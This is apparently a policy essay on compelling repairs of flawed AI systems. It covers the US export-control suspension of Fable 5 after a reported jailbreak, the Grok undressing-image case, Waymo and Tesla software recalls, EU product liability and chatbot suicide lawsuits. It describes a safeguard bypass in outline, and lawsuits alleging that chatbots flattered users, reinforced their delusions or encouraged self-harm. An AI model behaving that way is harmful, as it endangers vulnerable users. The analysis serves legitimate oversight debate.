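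Getting access to models is another difficulty. The Next Web reports that before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The AI Office can now fine a provider that refuses access, but a fine wouldn't give it test results that it needed within a week.

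The AI Office has also opened channels for downstream firms and providers' employees to report suspected breaches. The firm behind the doctors' assistant could use them to complain before anyone was injured if it suspected that its supplier was hiding a known flaw.

### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

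Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios reported that at least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

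Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

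At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they were, including in Anthropic's own office. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, Lutnick let around 100 organisations resume using Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, ending the order after 18 days. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, with a new classifier.

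### An export law used as a repair order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. He cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

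The second provision is a poor fit for Lutnick's order, which required a licence for every foreign national, whatever their country or occupation.

The larger legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A person who uses Fable 5 receives its answers, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

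The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. But export rules already deal with a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer doesn't count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

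Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and thinks the legal basis is plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and he thinks some of the model's answers might qualify if they helped with cyberattacks. He still calls the letter "standardless". An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

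Even if the order was lawful, export control was a strange way to get a model repaired. It regulates who may receive something, so Lutnick didn't have to specify what was wrong with Fable 5 or what Anthropic had to change. The demand to fix the jailbreak came in phone calls. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked what criteria the department would use to lift the order and who would decide, which Anthropic also needed to know (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

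### How serious the jailbreak was

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. These descriptions differ so much that a common measure of severity would have been useful, but the companies began drafting one only after the order.

Anthropic's strongest evidence is that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others can easily repeat them. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of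 line" with the findings.

The government's case also rests on the risk of further jailbreaks. According to Johnson in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon's report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to more dangerous abilities would soon follow. That worry was reasonable, because Anthropic itself describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and one team had found a gap in its safeguards within two days of release. But testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had already spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

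The Commerce Department has given only an outline of its own account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the testing centre in another part of the department. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, because this kind of letter didn't require it.

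According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This makes his answer puzzling, because it is hard to see how CAISI's analysis supported an emergency order if CAISI thought so highly of the old safeguards. CAISI may have changed its mind after further testing, or officials may have cared more about the model's abilities than about its safeguards.

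Other concerns probably played a part. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic had given Mythos to more organisations than officials had approved. One recipient was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. These concerns would explain why the order included Mythos 5, whose vetted users had little need for a jailbreak. They would also mean that repairing Fable 5's classifier could not have resolved the whole dispute.

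### What counted as proof of repair

Anthropic's main evidence of a repair was that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also produced more false alarms. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead.

Johnson gives the success rate as 99.9 per cent, which would mean at most one failure in 1,000 attempts, compared with one in 100 under Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's lower figure is the safer one to use. But Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made or whether the testers adapted their prompts to the new classifier, so the figure mainly shows that the original technique now rarely works. Anthropic adds that the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

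CAISI's testing is better evidence, since CAISI had no product to sell, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's conclusion. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and he wrote in his letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required". He did not give a failure rate or name a test that Fable 5 had passed in either statement.

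The government also wanted commitments about future conduct. Riegler and colleagues describe conditions on detecting security risks, working together on standards and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic committed to giving officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, notifying them of significant jailbreaks, and providing computing power for government tests. These commitments may improve safety more than the classifier, which addresses one technique, but they are harder for outsiders to check.

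The solution for Mythos 5 was to limit who could use it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use the model. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. Rozenshtein had warned that locking them out could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

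The evidence on whether the repair held is indirect. In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 using low-effort attacks, which suggests that the safeguards as a whole were still strong. But this is little evidence about whether a patient attacker could get Amazon's technique to work again by changing the wording.

### Acting before the facts are clear

The best argument for the order is that officials can lift a suspension, but the damage from a cyberattack is often permanent. Millions of people could have copied a working jailbreak within hours. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the view that a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice, because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical arguments later.

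Suppose, for illustration, that officials see a 1 per cent chance that attackers will use the jailbreak to do $20 billion of damage before anyone can assess it properly. The expected loss is $200 million. If suspending the model costs its users and its maker $50 million a day, it makes sense to suspend it for up to four days while experts investigate. Once they find that other public models can do the same things, the estimated risk falls, and the case for continuing the suspension gets much weaker.

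Anthropic had made that claim about other models by the evening of the order, and CAISI had the skills to check it. The suspension of Fable 5 still lasted 18 days, though one of a few days would have been much easier to defend.

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier models. This is persuasive because nobody knows how to build a model without narrow jailbreaks. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and repair vulnerabilities, including staff at the National Security Agency.

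The government didn't apply the same standard to everyone. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. That reasoning makes sense if the danger was the model's full abilities, but less sense if it was what Amazon's researchers had obtained from the model. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over a separate dispute, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but the government could have answered that accusation more easily if it had published a standard.

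Anthropic could have done more on the Friday. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic could have offered to block nearly all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 for a week while CAISI checked the report. This would have annoyed programmers, but teachers and translators could have kept using the model.

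The episode may also discourage companies from reporting flaws. Amazon's engineers joked that their company had "snitched". If reporting a flaw in a competitor's or partner's model can get that model withdrawn by the next evening, some companies will not report what they find, and others may exaggerate it.

In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train to be able to slow or shut down those models. Anthropic already had this ability, since it took both models offline in under five hours, but officials needed a standard for when to use it. The EU's procedure comes closer to providing one, because the Commission has to give reasons and hear the provider. It is also slower, and the AI Office hasn't yet shown that it can use the exception for urgent cases.

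### The sexualised images made with Grok

Regulators had dealt with a different kind of flaw a few months earlier. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok complied without a jailbreak and publicly posted pictures of women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or underwear.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models would not take effect for another seven months, so regulators used other laws. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. The Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. California's Attorney General sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok but lifted their blocks within weeks, after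 X gave assurances.

These laws mostly concern illegal content and what a platform does to prevent it, so the regulators didn't have to decide whether the flaw was in Grok's weights, its instructions or its filters. They also didn't have to estimate how much more people could do with Grok than with other tools, because the victims could show them the pictures.

On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but didn't change what Grok would generate. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal.

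The change only partly worked. After the announcement, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised versions. They reported in February that Grok's public account no longer produced such images in the same numbers, but that the separate chatbot still complied with most of their requests, even when they said the person in the photograph hadn't consented.

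The Fable 5 order was faster and far more drastic than the response to Grok, although the harm it was meant to prevent was hypothetical. Grok had already harmed people, yet it stayed online in most countries while regulators investigated. National security law let American officials act immediately. Most online-safety regulators either lacked that power or used it cautiously. The Grok repair was easier for outsiders to judge because journalists could test it with their own photographs.

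The AI Act's new ban on systems that make intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A picture of someone in a bikini may not count as intimate, so the ban might miss some of what Grok produced. The AI Office enforces the Act's prohibitions when one company provides both the system and its underlying model, and when a system is built into one of the largest online platforms. Grok meets both conditions. If the flaw returned, the Office could repeat the reporters' test through every way of accessing the model, using photographs of consenting adults, and count how often Grok complied.

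## Recalls and liability under product law

American carmakers have had to repair safety defects free of charge since 1974, and the same law now applies to the software that drives robotaxis. This is one of the few duties to repair AI that a regulator has enforced repeatedly, so there is some evidence of how well the repairs work. The United States has no comparable recall regime for chatbots, and bereaved families have instead sued chatbot makers for selling defective products. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier to bring for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

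### When a car's software is defective

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the American vehicle recall law. Guidance from NHTSA (2016) treats software, including the data it uses, as vehicle equipment. A vehicle or part has a defect if it fails a "significant number" of times in normal operation. "Significant" only means more than trivial. Whether a number of failures is significant depends on the failure rate, the rate in comparable vehicles, the importance of the part and the harm a failure could cause. Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

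NHTSA can establish that a part is defective from the part's record of failures on the road, without explaining why it fails. This suits neural networks, because it may be impossible to find which part of the network is at fault. When the cause is known, a software defect exists even if no car has failed yet.

The defect must also pose an unreasonable risk to safety, but nobody has to have been hurt. If the hazard is serious enough, even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries can justify a recall. Most reporting duties for AI models start much later than this.

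NHTSA's *49 C.F.R. Part 573* requires a manufacturer to report a defect within five working days after the manufacturer or NHTSA decides that it affects safety. The manufacturer must also send owners a clear description of the defect and the risk. U.S. Code's *Title 49* requires the manufacturer to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation. An owner whose car isn't adequately repaired within a reasonable time is entitled to a replacement or refund, and a delay of more than 60 days normally counts as unreasonable.

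A recall doesn't require owners to return their cars. In 2021, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped its Autopilot driver-assistance software recognise parked emergency vehicles, but it did not file a recall notice (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices*, 2021). NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice whenever an update sent over the internet mitigates a safety defect.

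This rule prevents carmakers from fixing defects without disclosing them. The notice puts the fault, the number of affected vehicles and the promised repair on the public record, so NHTSA can later check whether the repair worked. An American chatbot company, by contrast, can usually retune a filter overnight without telling anyone what was wrong.

### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released new driving software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the interaction between the two sometimes caused the software to classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

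The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after finishing the repair. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault and 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA, its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Testing before release could easily miss a flaw this rare.

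Waymo's repair may not have fixed the problem. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining school bus incidents in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

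NHTSA's count doesn't prove the update was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the repair was much longer, so more incidents could occur even at a lower rate. The later incidents may also have another cause. But a child stepping off a bus is in the same danger whatever the cause, so NHTSA is right to ask about the behaviour as well as the original error.

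### Waymo and the closed freeways

A second Waymo fault more clearly recurred after the company had taken precautions. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced new precautions, but on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. By 29 June, Waymo had updated all 3,871 affected vehicles.

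Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents, again without injuries. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that California banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways and that Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo has recalled 4,488 vehicles but has no lasting repair yet, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

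This is a sensible remedy, like taking the email tool away from the doctors' assistant, because it works even if the car can't recognise a cone. Waymo also limited where its cars could drive after a recall in May, when NHTSA recorded that the software might let them enter standing water.

### Tesla's drivers

In December 2023, Tesla issued its largest Autopilot recall, covering 2,031,220 vehicles, because the software's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role.

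Tesla's update made some warnings larger, monitored drivers more strictly and suspended Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8 per cent of those recalled, had received it, according to the company's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

The high installation rate doesn't show that the update worked. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency opened a query in April 2024 after 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When the agency's testers obscured the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began.

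One part of the repair dealt with drivers who accidentally switched off the automatic steering by nudging the wheel and didn't notice. A new setting would also switch off the cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably. But Tesla left the setting off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Five of the 20 crashes involved this kind of accidental override. In its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left other safety-related updates out of the recall, and demanded internal documents, including drafts.

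Some software recalls do fix the problem. Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's power steering after a remote update addressed voltage irregularities and stress on circuit boards. That fault had an identifiable physical cause. Driving software, however, has to handle school buses, road works and inattentive drivers in far more variations than engineers can list, and chatbots have to handle similarly varied conversations.

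### The new European liability rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies after someone has been harmed. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

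The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. A patient could claim under it if the doctors' assistant left a "not" out of a summary and she had a stroke as a result. The Directive doesn't cover a breach of privacy by itself, so she would need to claim under another law if the assistant forwarded her letters to a stranger.

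She could sue the firm that sells the assistant and, if the model was a defective component, the model's provider too. If both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either. The provider has a defence if it can show that the firm's design of the assistant was to blame, so who pays could depend on tests that trace the flaw to its source.

Under the previous Directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. A manufacturer now loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as this was within its control. If a model summarised letters correctly when the firm bought access to it, but an update in March made it start dropping words, the provider can't defend itself by pointing out that the original version was fine.

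Control includes the ability to supply updates. A provider that runs its model on its own servers has that ability. A provider of open weights can publish a corrected version, but it isn't responsible if a user fails to install it. The Directive makes a provider liable if a missing update injures someone, though it doesn't require anyone to issue updates. The provider's liability to the victim isn't reduced if a hacker exploited the gap.

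Proof is often the hardest part of a case about AI. Under the Directive, if a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The patient's lawyers could ask for the 400 test summaries in which the assistant dropped "not" 12 times. If the company refuses to comply with the court's order, the court must presume that the product was defective.

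The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may have to show only that a defect or its link to the harm is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient can't normally rely on the Directive against a company. Courts there must interpret existing law to fit the Directive where they can, but they can't rewrite a statute. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification, including one made through an update, may bring them under the new ones.

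### Chatbots in American courts

American courts have traditionally distinguished products from ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that a publisher wasn't liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on its encyclopedia of mushrooms, because product liability didn't extend to the ideas in a book. A chatbot's wrong answer about paracetamol seems similar to a wrong entry about a mushroom, except that the encyclopedia gives every reader the same text, while the chatbot writes its answer for a particular person and may have been told that she has liver disease.

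*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this distinction. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also allowed a claim against Google as an alleged component supplier, which is relevant to any company whose model runs inside another company's app.

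In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle the case and similar ones brought by other families. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's early decision, and no jury considered whether the app was defective.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits that month, and in several they blamed GPT-4o's flattering behaviour. In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Product law can protect bystanders like her, who never agreed to any terms of use.

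Much of the argument over AI liability has been about which law should apply. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

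### No single use and no agreed safer design

A regulator can list most of what a car should do because cars are for driving on roads, but there is no such list for a general-purpose model. People may also expect a different level of safety when they use a model to check a medicine than when they use it to write a poem.

Courts can handle this by judging each use separately. A provider that knows millions of people ask its chatbot about medicines can't plausibly call that use unforeseeable, even if its terms forbid relying on the answers. Tesla's manuals told drivers to pay attention, but NHTSA still expected the car to account for drivers who didn't. The same reasoning would weaken OpenAI's argument about its terms of use, although American courts give more weight to some kinds of misuse than to others.

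The lack of an agreed safer design is a harder problem. In many American states, a claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. For a car, an engineer can add a shield to the fuel tank, work out what it costs and repeat the crash test. Alternative designs for a model usually have drawbacks. For example, a filter strict enough to stop more of the dangerous medical answers also blocks more harmless questions. Whether the filter makes the model safer depends on what people do when they can't get an answer.

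Claimants can avoid some of this difficulty by alleging defects in the product around the model. Age checks, parental controls and a rule that ends certain conversations are features that an expert can describe and a competitor may already have. Claimants can also compare the model with its rivals, as NHTSA compares cars, or with its own previous version. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within days, which showed that a less flattering alternative existed.

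California makes design defects easier for claimants to prove. Since 1978, once a claimant shows that a product's design caused an injury, the state's courts have required the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a case like *Raine*, uncertainty about the best design could therefore weaken OpenAI's case more than the family's.

### Does liability encourage repair?

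In theory, liability makes a company repair a flaw whenever the repair costs less than the expected claims. But many people harmed by a bad summary will never know that an AI wrote it, so they won't sue. Suppose a flaw would cause $10 million of injuries and cost $2 million to repair. A company that had to pay for every injury would repair it. If only one victim in ten realises the model was responsible and sues successfully, the company expects to pay $1 million, and leaving the flaw alone is cheaper.

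Companies have changed their products after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines filed their case, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025. The lawsuits probably contributed, since each complaint described particular features that a company could change, but journalists, legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies at the time.

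The risk is that a company learns to avoid recording flaws in writing. A 2008 General Motors presentation discouraged staff from using words such as "defect" in internal documents. NHTSA published it in 2014 while investigating ignition switches linked to many deaths. A model provider produces far more written evidence of flaws, because finding them is a routine part of its work. On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged in a blog post that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which was useful to both the public and the family's lawyers.

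In US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective. California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version of this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, so claimants there may be able to use the repair as evidence. Neither rule excludes test results from before the injury. A provider is therefore in a much weaker position if its records show that it found a flaw months before the injury and didn't repair it.

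Staying ignorant doesn't protect a company, at least where liability doesn't depend on carelessness. Under the European Directive, a company can defend itself by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless the country has removed that defence. The test is what anyone could have known while the company controlled the product, not what the company itself knew, so a provider gains nothing by cancelling its search for a jailbreak that researchers have already published. But in a negligence case, proof that the company knew of a danger can greatly help the claimant, so companies are more tempted not to look.

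Car recalls suggest a way to reduce the temptation not to look for flaws. A manufacturer has to report any defect it identifies, and outsiders can often find defects without the manufacturer's help. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, so the company's own logs weren't the only evidence. But hardly anyone except the user and the provider sees a chatbot conversation, so liability for chatbots would work better alongside a duty to test for serious flaws and keep the results. Lawmakers could also bar claimants from treating a company's quick report or repair of a flaw as an admission of fault, while still letting them use the underlying facts. A company that found, reported and repaired a flaw would then be in a better position in court than one that had never looked.
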